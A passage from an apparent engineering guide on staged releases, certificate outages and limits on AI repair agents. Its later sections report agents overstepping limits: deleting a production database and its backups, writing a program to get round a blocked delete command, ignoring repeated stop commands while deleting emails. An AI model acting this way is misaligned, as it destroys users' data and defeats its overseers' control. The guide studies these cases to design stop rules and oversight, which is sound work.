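| To 1 per cent first | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

A fault in a small group may take longer to notice, but it would have to go unnoticed for 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, to do as much harm as the release to everyone.

The second row assumes that the first group reveals the fault. If it reveals only 90 per cent of faults, and the rest reach every server before anyone notices them, the average harm per bad setting is 10,900 server-minutes. Shrinking the first group to 0.1 per cent would reduce that only to 10,090, while catching 95 per cent of faults in the original group would reduce it to 5,950. Once the first group is small, making more faults show up there reduces harm more than shrinking the group further.

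### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Service Control is the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy, but all the copies use quota policies that Google replicates worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on what happened when one of those policies was faulty.

On 29 May, Google released new code for quota checks in Service Control, region by region. The release went smoothly because the faulty part ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no policies of that kind existed yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database. Copies reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again everywhere.

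Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered its fault. The code lacked a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off until the team turns it on for one group at a time, starting with internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for this code, which was ready to release after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, copies of the program overloaded a database by all reading it at once as they restarted, because they didn't wait a random, increasing time between attempts. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) includes Google's preliminary times, which put the end of the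 outage three hours after the start. The outage also took down Google's status page and some customers' monitoring, so those customers couldn't tell what was wrong.

Google froze both changes to Service Control and manual policy pushes. It promised to spread policy data gradually from then on, even when the business wants it everywhere at once. It also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. If a quota check fails, the system is supposed to let the request through.

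### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks. Its bot detector relies on a file of features, the traits of a request that a model uses to predict whether a program sent it. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network.

As Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers began changing the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, and the query started to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare was using about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the 200 that the software handling traffic could load. The newer version of the software crashed, and the older one kept running but scored all traffic as if it came from bots.

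The permission change reached the database gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one. Service failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down too.

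Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had an older one in place by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Checking the file's size before release would have prevented the outage, and releasing it to one group first would have contained it. Cloudflare already released its software in stages, starting with its own employees and then customers on free plans. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had never done this for configuration. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration in stages, monitors health and reverts changes automatically. Where possible, a server that can't read a new file now keeps using the last good one.

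### Let's Encrypt, 16 December 2025

A change that goes out machine by machine can still go too far before anyone stops it. Let's Encrypt wanted to change how its hypervisors, the physical machines that run its virtual machines, detect a broken network link. According to Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025), the new setting was sound. To apply it, engineers restarted the networking on each machine. They expected a brief interruption, but the network stayed down. They stopped after restarting it on a third of the production machines.

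They had skipped the test environment because its machines already had the new setting. The setting worked on those machines, but nobody had tried switching a running machine to it.

Let's Encrypt was supposed to keep working after losing a third of its machines. But in each region, the machines it lost included the one hosting the virtual machine that keeps track of the databases. A badly configured health check then shut down every job that used a database, and the jobs couldn't restart without that virtual machine. No one could get a certificate from either data centre between 15:45 and 16:30 UTC. Engineers ended the outage by restarting a dead hypervisor or moving the virtual machine to a healthy one.

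Afterwards, Let's Encrypt planned to standardise its machines' settings, keep them under version control and replace the database management system. The 45-minute outage probably did little harm to anyone renewing with weeks to spare, because a renewal program can try again the next day. An operator whose certificate had already expired that afternoon would have had to wait.

### Faults that get through

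Releasing a change in stages doesn't catch a fault that the health checks don't cover. On 3 December 2025, DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer network, upgraded 20 gateway machines. Its software upgraded them one at a time over the day and paused after each until any alerts for that machine had cleared. According to DFINITY's postmortem, the new version could not load its TLS certificate, so each upgraded machine refused all connections. No alert tested for that, so the software moved on to the next machine.

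Users didn't notice because the programs that send traffic to the gateways picked the healthiest ones. This also hid the fault until the last machine failed, and then the whole network was unreachable for 28 minutes. Requiring a successful connection from outside after the first upgrade would have stopped the release with 19 machines still working. DFINITY added such a test and proposed waiting 24 hours after upgrading the first one or two machines.

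Google's fault was different because no measurement could have found it before 12 June. It sat in production for two weeks until a policy triggered it, and waiting longer after the release would have made no difference. A better approach is to trigger such faults deliberately, soon after the change. After removing docs-staging from DNS, Bazel could have ordered a new certificate from the same authority with the old list of domains. That order would have failed the same day instead of weeks later. A test order for the Go address after OpenTelemetry added its CAA record would have failed too.

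Certificates can also bypass the stages if they are distributed as shared data, as Google's policy was. If all the servers read their certificate from one central store, replacing the file there changes the certificate on every server at its next reload. The operator can avoid this by saving the new certificate under a new name and switching one group of servers to it at a time.

A release can also move on before enough users have tried the change. If a share $p$ of clients refuse the new certificate, the chance that $n$ independent connections all succeed is:

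$$P(\text{no failure seen}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose one client in 200 lacks a root certificate that the new file relies on. The chance that no client has hit the problem is 61 per cent after 100 connections and 5 per cent after 600. A server that receives one new connection a second reaches 600 in 10 minutes, while one that receives one a minute needs 10 hours. The count should include only new connections. Some clients, such as nightly backup programs, won't appear in any daytime sample, so at least one stage should last a full day.

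### Staggering end dates

An operator can't roll out a certificate's expiry in stages. But, as a reader of Hochstein's blog suggested, it can give groups of servers certificates with different expiry dates, so that the certificates don't all expire at once as Azure's storage certificates did.

Suppose 1,000 servers share one 47-day certificate, which a program renews every 31 days. The operator divides the servers into ten groups and gives each group its own certificate and private key for the same domain names. In the first round, the program renews the first group's certificate after 3 days, the second group's after 6, and so on up to 30 days for the tenth. After that, it renews each certificate every 31 days, so the groups' renewals stay about three days apart.

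Suppose a credential breaks, every renewal starts to fail, and nobody gets an alert. The first group's certificate expires 16 to 20 days later, and a tenth of the servers go down. Staff then have about three days to replace the next certificate before it expires. If clients or load balancers try another server when one refuses a connection, users may hardly notice.

Dividing servers into groups with separate certificates doesn't reduce the average harm from unrelated failures. Ten certificates have ten times as many chances to fail as one, but each failure takes down a tenth as many servers. Dividing them helps when one cause affects all the groups and staff learn about it from the first. That pattern was more common in the outages described earlier.

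The operator also has to track ten private keys and about 118 renewals a year instead of 12, and stay within the certificate authority's limit on certificates for the same names. An emergency replacement puts every group back on the same date, so the operator has to repeat the first round afterwards. Where one load balancer presents a single certificate to everyone, as at Bazel, the operator can't split the renewal into groups.

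It takes less work to let one unimportant server fail early. The operator puts one of Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates on a little-used server and renews it with the same program, credentials and DNS provider as the others. If one of those shared parts breaks, this certificate expires within six days, at least ten days before any of the 47-day certificates. This test wouldn't reveal a fault in another certificate's list of domains.

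### Putting agents on the same release path

An agent's changes should go through the same release system as everyone else's. Because an agent can prepare a repair in minutes at any hour, its operator may be tempted to let it send changes directly to the servers. Cloudflare's feature file went out that way, and an ordinary database query was enough to cause a worldwide outage. At Amazon, a team member reviews every change before it enters the release system, and the software blocks any unreviewed change.

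The agent would write the change and submit it. The release software would then choose the groups, read the health measures and decide whether to widen the release. If the agent made those decisions, a mistaken theory about a fault could lead it both to write a bad change and to misread the results. After November, Cloudflare decided to check the files it generates as strictly as files from its customers, and an agent's output should get the same checks.

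Whether a change is safe also depends on when it happens. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, every action an agent proposes goes through a risk assessment covering other releases in progress, current incidents and the time of day. Taking a group of servers out of service may normally be low-risk but become high-risk when a region is at its busiest. Similarly, Google Cloud says that returning a program to an earlier version is generally safe but can be unsafe in some states of the system.

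Several agents can also cause an outage with actions that are each safe alone. Suppose a service needs seven of its ten servers. Three agents respond to three alerts, each sees ten working servers, and each restarts two. Six servers are now down, leaving four. To prevent this, the agents need to share a single limit on how many servers can be down at once. Before a restart, an agent would reserve the servers it needs, and the system would refuse further reservations once two servers were reserved. Reservations should expire after a few minutes in case an agent stops partway through.

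Google strongly advises testing only one change at a time, because overlapping tests make it hard to tell which change did the harm. For agents, that means releasing one change at a time per service and queuing the rest. Amazon's software blocks new releases while a serious alarm is active. Its developers can override the block when the change would fix the problem, but an agent should have to ask a person.

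A rate limit caps the damage when all these checks miss something. If an agent changes $r$ servers a minute, and the operator stops and reverses everything $d$ minutes after the first bad change, then:

$$\text{harm in server-minutes} = \frac{r \times d^2}{2}$$

If a bad change reaches 10 servers a minute and takes 10 minutes to detect, the harm is 500 server-minutes. Doubling the rate doubles the harm, but doubling the detection time quadruples it, because more servers receive the change and the first ones stay broken for longer. However, at 10 servers a minute, a good change takes nearly 17 hours to reach 10,000 servers.

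The limit on how quickly agents can make changes has to count affected servers rather than requests, since a single edit to a shared file can change every server. It should also apply to all agents combined. Otherwise, ten agents each limited to 10 servers a minute could together change 100 a minute.

### Emergencies and urgent patches

Releasing a security patch in stages can also do harm, because attackers can exploit the servers that don't have it yet. This risk has grown as AI models find vulnerabilities faster. But a series of outages in November 2026 raised the opposite worry, that operators were patching too quickly.

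*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several outages. Microsoft's Exchange Online was down for nearly a day from Thursday 12 November, leaving 450 million users without email. On Friday, a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages US air traffic, led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Some applications used by United Airlines pilots failed for half an hour a few days later, and an internal network at the National Security Agency failed on Tuesday. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before.

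The operators' explanations give only limited support to the theory that haste caused the outages. Microsoft blamed two bugs. One had appeared the day before, which would fit a hurried change, but the other had gone undetected for three months. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed its trouble on the Monday on an internal software bug, and that the FAA blamed a flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb saw a familiar pattern of cascading failures unrelated to AI-written code. David Woods, an engineering professor, argued that organisations are cutting out tests and safeguards to move faster.

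The month may not have been unusual for outages. The outage tracker Downdetector counted three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five, although it received nearly 6 million US problem reports in one week, the most in a year. These outages are weak evidence for or against staged releases, because none of the published explanations describes the stages a change went through.

Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, is more informative because it began with an urgent security fix. To block attacks on a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect. That change went out gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a second change, which reached every server within seconds. The second change triggered a bug that had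 been in the older traffic software for years, and about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

The protective change was released in stages and caused no outage. The outage came from the instant change, which protected nobody and could have waited. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

For urgent changes, Amazon shortens the waits but keeps every stage. It has its most senior engineers review the change, holds back other changes that could interfere, and has people watch the release as it happens. The example below uses invented times to show how normal and urgent releases might compare for a certificate on 1,000 servers.

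| Servers with the new certificate | Routine wait | Urgent wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 500 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | Release complete after about 2.5 days | Release complete after 2 hours 45 minutes |

The routine plan fits easily into the 16 days left on a certificate when renewal is due, and the urgent plan fits into the 24 hours that an authority may allow before revoking a certificate. So the operator rarely has a reason to install the replacement everywhere at once, even after a key leaks.

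For a security patch, the choice depends on how much harm each minute of waiting does. If stages would prevent nearly all of the harm from a bad patch, they are worth the wait when:

$$p \times d \times c > w \times h$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the patch causes an outage, $d$ is how long the outage would last, $c$ is its harm per minute, $w$ is the extra wait, and $h$ is the expected harm per minute from staying unpatched. Suppose one patch in 100 would cause a three-hour outage, and a fast staged release adds 20 minutes. The stages are worthwhile if a minute of outage does at least 11 times as much harm as a minute without the patch. That is likely when a flaw has been public for days and nobody is attacking yet. If an attack is already taking the service down, the stages aren't worthwhile, because a minute of waiting does as much harm as a minute of outage.

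Operators therefore need a fast route for a few emergency actions. Google's off switch reached every region about 15 minutes after it was ready, and a release lasting days would have been far too slow. But an emergency action can also run untested code. The change that took down part of Cloudflare in December used a kill switch, a tool for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The tool had worked many times and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before. Operators should limit an agent's fast route to actions they have already rehearsed on the same kind of target.

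## Undoing changes and stopping an agent that is making things worse

When a staged release goes wrong, the release software restores the old version. An expired certificate can't be fixed this way and has to be replaced with a new one. If a certificate expires at noon, restoring the server's files to their 11 a.m. state brings back the same certificate, which clients now refuse. Setting the server's clock back doesn't help either, because clients check the expiry date against their own clocks.

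An operator needs to know which of an agent's actions are reversible before giving it write access. The operator also needs a way to stop the agent when its repairs are failing, even if the agent doesn't notice.

### What an operator can take back

*POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for screening agents' tool calls, uses a definition from automated planning research in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Changing a load balancer route is reversible in this sense because the operator can write the old route back, although requests that failed in the meantime stay failed.

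Sometimes the operator can't undo an action and can only compensate for it. If an agent revokes the wrong certificate, nobody can cancel the revocation, but the operator can install a new certificate. Database designers use a pattern for this called the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step of a long job has a compensating step, and if the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a recent tool that does this for agents depends on the compensating steps existing and succeeding. For example, an operator who has used up the certificate authority's request limit can't get a new certificate that day to compensate for a revocation.

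Some actions can be neither undone nor compensated for. Once an agent has posted a private key in a public place, no later step makes it secret again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. By that standard, the same command can be reversible on one system and irreversible on another. Deleting a server is reversible if a script can rebuild it in five minutes, but if the server held the only copy of the data, that data is lost.

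*Revisable by Design* distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's memory. Software can always roll an agent's memory back to an earlier point, but the agent's changes to the world remain, and the agent may repeat them because it no longer remembers making them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a tool that guards against this by keeping a separate log of irreversible effects.

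Retries carry a similar risk. An agent that gets no reply to a request can't tell whether the request failed or the reply was lost. According to the same paper, a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if running the request twice has the same effect as running it once, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. An agent can safely repeat a request for a web server to reload its certificate, but before ordering a certificate again, it should check whether the certificate authority has already issued one.

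*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool declare, before an agent uses it, how far its effects can be reversed. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". According to its specification, these labels should not be trusted unless they come from a trusted source, so an operator should first try the change and its reversal on a test server.

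When it acts, the agent also has to save whatever it would need to undo the action. If it overwrites a DNS record without keeping the old value, it can't put that value back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that most of the systems it covers have no way to undo an action based on bad information.

### Azure, 29 February 2012

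Automatic repair can spread a fault even when each step is sensible, as Microsoft found in 2012. Its cloud, then named Windows Azure, ran customers' programs on virtual machines in clusters of about 1,000 servers. A Fabric Controller managed each cluster, and the same kind of program complicated the certificate repair a year later. Every server had a host program, and every virtual machine on it had a guest program. When a virtual machine first started, its guest program created a "transfer certificate" so that the host program could send it encrypted passwords and keys.

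Microsoft's postmortem explains how a date error in that certificate spread from server to server:

1. The guest program set the certificate's end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist. The guest program couldn't create the certificate and shut down.
2. The host program waited 25 minutes to hear from the guest, then set up the virtual machine again and restarted it.
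3. After three such failures in a row, the host program reported a hardware fault, on the assumption that a software fault would have produced an error message.
4. The Fabric Controller marked the server "Human Investigate" and moved its virtual machines to other servers, which Microsoft calls service healing.
5. Each virtual machine started afresh on its new server, needed a new transfer certificate, and failed in the same way.

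If a server held five virtual machines and each moved to a different server, one condemned server could lead to five more after 75 minutes, then another 25 servers, then another 125. All of these servers had working hardware.

When the number of servers in a cluster that had reached "Human Investigate" hit a limit, Microsoft's Fabric Controller stopped healing and software updates across the whole cluster and left the problem to people. The bug took effect at 16:00 Pacific time on 28 February (midnight UTC). Many clusters were in the middle of an update that created new virtual machines, and they hit the limit at 17:15, exactly three 25-minute waits later. Alarms alerted staff, and developers found the bug at 18:38.

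The limit was based on a count of failed servers, so it worked even though neither the software nor the staff had identified the cause yet. The healing program was acting on a wrong diagnosis, and more evidence of the same kind would only have reinforced it.

At 18:55 Microsoft, for the first time, stopped customers worldwide from deploying, updating or resizing their applications, so that they wouldn't create more virtual machines. Engineers then wrote a corrected guest program, tested it, and tried it on one production cluster. At 02:11 they began sending it to the rest, and by 05:23 most clusters were back to normal.

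Seven clusters had only just begun the update when the bug struck, and the engineers chose to return them to the older host program, with a corrected guest program. They tested the combination on one server, where the virtual machines started and looked healthy. A normal update would have taken many hours because it avoids taking down all of a customer's machines together. The engineers were confident enough to send this one to every server at once, which Microsoft calls a "blast" update.

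The package contained the older host program and a networking component written for the newer one, and the two didn't work together. The test had not included a network connection. At 02:47 every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that had been healthy all night. Some of these machines ran Azure's login and messaging services, so applications in other clusters failed too.

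The engineers meant to roll back, but they installed a mixture of old and new parts that had never run in production. A rollback is itself a change and needs the same stages and outside checks as any other. They tested the next package for network connections, then at 05:40 sent that one everywhere at once too. This was easier to justify because the virtual machines were already cut off, so a bad package could do little further harm. Most were working by 08:00, but the repeated changes had corrupted some servers, and staff repaired those by hand until 02:15 the next morning, 34 hours after the bug first took effect.

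Afterwards, Microsoft decided to report guest failures immediately instead of after 75 minutes, and to distinguish software faults from hardware faults. It also decided to build finer controls, because turning off all management had prevented customers from managing applications that still worked.

### AWS, 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. It uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records to direct clients to the right load balancers, too many to keep up to date without automation. A program called the Planner periodically writes a new plan for the records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in different places so that updates continue if one or two fail.

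AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors left the service without an address in its Northern Virginia region. An Enactor checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One Enactor passed this check but was then unusually delayed. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and began to delete old plans. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and this removed all the network addresses behind that regional address.

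The automation couldn't repair this because no Enactor could apply another plan without the missing record of the active plan. The failure began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS at 00:38 and had manually restored the records by 02:25.

Another automated system, which manages AWS's physical servers, then ran into trouble. It has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that new leases expired before it finished, and it queued more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several things, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines from 04:14, and the leases were restored by 05:28.

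New servers were now starting before their network settings arrived. Health checks found some of them unreachable, removed working load-balancer capacity, put it back, and removed it again. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which let all the healthy machines back into service. They turned it on again at 14:09, and the disruption ended at 14:20, more than 14 hours after it began.

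An agent could easily repeat the Enactor's mistake, because it may spend minutes reasoning between reading a setting and changing it. Checking the setting again just before the write helps, but another program can still change it between the check and the write. It is better for the write to include the version number the agent read, so the system refuses the change if the setting has been altered since. A clean-up program needs a similar condition and should never delete anything in use, however old it is.

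AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, similar to Microsoft's 2012 limit. Another addition is a test of the lease recovery process, which its engineers had to improvise.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

In the comparison with AOI, STRATUS sometimes tried repairs before finishing its diagnosis. It also has the most exact published rule for undoing an agent's work, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call transactional no-regression. Under this rule, the system must be able to undo any failed repair, and no finished repair may leave things worse than before.

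The rule needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state $s$ as:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service promises (such as a maximum response time), and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses the weights, which are all positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

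STRATUS has four agents, for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing. The first two can only read. A repair then goes as follows:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other STRATUS agent can change anything.
2. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
3. The repair agent runs its plan, which may have at most 20 commands. Each command that changes something needs a matching way to undo it, or STRATUS refuses it. Some deletions become moves to a backup disk. Before each change, STRATUS puts the old state of the affected part on a stack.
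4. STRATUS measures severity again. If the system is running and severity is no higher than before, the change stays.
5. Otherwise the undo agent works down the stack and restores each part, the latest change first. It follows the list mechanically and makes no choices of its own.

In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 when the agent begins. A bad repair raises it to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and severity returns to 15. In another example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a server, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. If $b$ is the severity when STRATUS first detects the fault, STRATUS guarantees that the severity $\mu(s) \le b$ whenever no repair is in progress. This can be proved one step at a time, since reading changes nothing, a repair that is kept can't have raised severity, and undoing a repair restores the state before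 it.

The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, and that every repair has a limited length. It also assumes that the system doesn't change while agents read, which isn't true in production. A second certificate may expire during the diagnosis and push severity above $b$ even though no agent has changed anything. The rule therefore limits the harm the agent does but doesn't guarantee that the system won't get worse.

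The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so engineers and other automation can still write. AWS deliberately ran three Enactors at once so that one could fail safely, and a single lock would have reduced that protection. Chen and colleagues concede that undoing a change exactly remains difficult when it involves data inside an application or systems outside the operator's control.

The severity score also has gaps. With all weights set to one, a repair that clears three minor alerts and breaks two machines counts as an improvement. The score also misses delayed damage. If an agent had removed docs-staging from Bazel's DNS, no alert would have fired for weeks, and STRATUS would have kept the change. Severity can also rise during a repair, before the undo begins. Chen and colleagues call this the hidden path because users see it but other agents don't.

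*POLAR* objects that STRATUS works out its undo steps during the repair, so nobody can examine them until afterwards. STRATUS does refuse commands that have no undo, which partly answers the objection. But a reviewer who approves a repair in advance would want to see the exact undo steps, and POLAR tries to derive them before the agent acts.

The results come from two benchmarks with live test systems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 faults on the first and nine of 18 on the second. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of it to see what mattered:

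| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, faults repaired of 13 | ITBench, faults repaired of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes each failed repair, then tries again | 9 | 9 |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 | 9 |
| Tries once | 2 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, six of the nine repairs depended on undoing. Without it, each new attempt began from whatever the last one had broken. On ITBench, undoing made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, the artificial fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the failing program. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or an expired certificate. The evidence that undoing helps an agent find the right repair therefore comes from a handful of test problems with an old model. The argument for undoing as a safeguard holds even if the agent never finds the repair.

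Nobody has published comparable figures for STRATUS in production, which is typical of the field. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed research on the reliability and scale of cloud and AI systems. Of 1,003 studies whose abstracts showed how the researchers tested their ideas, 15.8 per cent used production data or a production system.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

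An undo stack doesn't help if the agent destroys the saved state that the stack would restore. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database of the course platform for DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free technical courses. Its founder, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, had nightly backups, but he lost those too. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains how the mistake happened.

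Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description and records everything it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so the state file now listed the live system. When deleting items one by one became awkward, the agent proposed a single Terraform command that removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought the file still listed only duplicates and let the command run.

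AWS deleted the automatic backups together with the database. Grigorev paid for a better support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and learned that AWS still had a copy that customers can't see. AWS took 24 hours to restore it. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. In April, PocketOS lost its backups in much the same way when its agent deleted the volume that held them.

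Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage that is separate from both the database and Terraform. Each night a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, so he learns within a day if a backup doesn't work. He turned on AWS's deletion protection, and he runs Terraform commands himself.

These copies would survive another mistaken Terraform command, but they might not survive an agent with broad access to his AWS account. He kept everything in one account to save effort, and someone with enough access can remove the protection. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he accepts this as a reasonable trade-off for a one-person project but says that a larger team should separate the accounts completely. He also repeats a social media story about an agent that found its delete command blocked and wrote a program to delete the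 files instead. STRATUS has the same weakness because it blocks dangerous commands by rule and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, may not recognise them all.

An operator should keep backups in an account for which the agent has no credentials. For certificates, the most useful backups are the DNS records, the server settings and the inventory. Private keys matter less, because the operator can usually create a new key and get a new certificate within minutes, and every extra copy of a key increases the risk of theft.

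### Whether an agent should respond first

Boris Tane, an engineer who is building a company around the idea, wants agents to respond first to every alert. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that teams have always set alert thresholds to protect people's sleep. They ignore small warnings, such as slow requests becoming 3 per cent slower, because people can't look into them all, but an agent can. The agent would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate several theories at once when the problem is real, and then make the repair or submit one for review. It would page an engineer only when it was stuck, "with the evidence already assembled".

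Much of this suits certificates, because a first failed renewal is the kind of weak signal that people ignore. Tane also advises teams to start cautiously, by giving an agent read access, pointing it at the noisiest alert, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many problems well, but he worries about complicated failures that an agent doesn't recognise as beyond its ability. The agent tries a repair, makes things worse, and tries again. When people finally join, they have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to undo its changes while it makes new ones.

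He argues that a program has to be more complex to handle more situations, and that people find more complex programs harder to predict. He thinks better models won't necessarily help, because they may become more capable without becoming more like human colleagues. He points to incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

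Hochstein is making a prediction and doesn't cite an outage that went this way. The Azure and AWS outages come close, though they involved much simpler programs. At AWS, engineers had to turn off the automatic failover to get healthy machines back into service. At Azure, guest programs had been failing for 75 minutes before staff heard about it, and a preset limit, rather than staff, stopped the healing. Tane's plan works only if the agent can tell that it is stuck. Azure's software didn't recognize that it was stuck, because its rules treated three silent restarts as a sign of broken hardware.

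The two differ more on whether an agent should make changes than on whether it should investigate. A team at Anthropic already uses an agent as first responder when its systems for testing and releasing code fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, the agent traced 44 missing tests to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and said it was safe to reverse. A colleague reversed it, and the agent confirmed the result three minutes later. An engineer reviews most repairs before they reach production, although a separate agent can turn new features up or down by itself. Anthropic is describing its own product, on systems that its own engineers use, and it admits that the agent's first theory is sometimes wrong. When an engineer reviews the repair, a wrong theory wastes some of their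 time, but an agent that could act on it might cause the outage that Hochstein describes.

### Stop rules

A stop rule ends an agent's write access when a preset condition occurs. A separate program has to apply the rule, because an agent that has misdiagnosed the problem will usually find a reason to try again. The settings below are examples for an agent that repairs failed certificate renewals and installations.

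| Condition | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Two with the same result, or three in all | The agent keeps read access and hands over |
| Worsening health | A server that accepted connections before the agent's change refuses them afterwards | The release software undoes the change, if it can, and the agent hands over |
| Elapsed time | 15 minutes after users lose service, or ten days before expiry | The person on duty takes over |
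| Halt command | Anyone on duty gives it | All the agent's write access ends at once |

The setting for **attempts** borrows from *RELAY* (2026), a system that repairs old software so that it builds again. Its automatic rules stop when two attempts in a row end in the same failure, or when the next step would go beyond what they may change. A failed attempt is also evidence that the agent has misunderstood the fault. Let $u$ be the chance that it understood the fault to begin with, and $s$ the chance that a repair works if it did. If a repair based on a wrong theory never works, then after $k$ failures:

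$$P(\text{next attempt works}) = s \times \frac{u(1-s)^k}{u(1-s)^k + (1-u)}$$

With invented values of 80 per cent for $u$ and 60 per cent for $s$, the first attempt has a 48 per cent chance of working. The chance falls to 37 per cent for the second, 23 for the third and 12 for the fourth. This calculation applies to an agent that keeps its theory between attempts, whereas STRATUS can change its plan. On more than 30 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS used at least five of its nine retries. Retrying that often makes sense on a test system, where a failed attempt harms nobody, but in production each failed attempt may affect users before the software undoes it.

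To detect **worsening health**, the software should compare the current state with the state before the agent's first action, because an agent that is allowed to make things slightly worse on each attempt can do a lot of damage in ten. The operator also needs a limit across all servers and agents, like the one that stopped Azure's healing, because each repair may look successful locally. Undoing a change isn't always right. If the old certificate expired during the attempt, restoring it would lock everyone out, so the software should leave the new one where it works and call a person.

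The limit on **elapsed time** runs from the moment users lose service, not from when the agent starts work. The outside check should page someone as soon as it fails, without waiting for this limit to run out. The agent can work while that person wakes up and logs in, then stop once they are ready. This departs from Tane's plan and will sometimes wake an engineer for a problem the agent has already solved, but it prevents the late arrival that Hochstein fears. Before a certificate expires there is no such hurry, and the ten-day setting matches when the person on duty hears that users still receive the old certificate.

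A halt command has to work even if the agent ignores it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how such agents fail people, describes an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecommunications company, an agent that managed incidents kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

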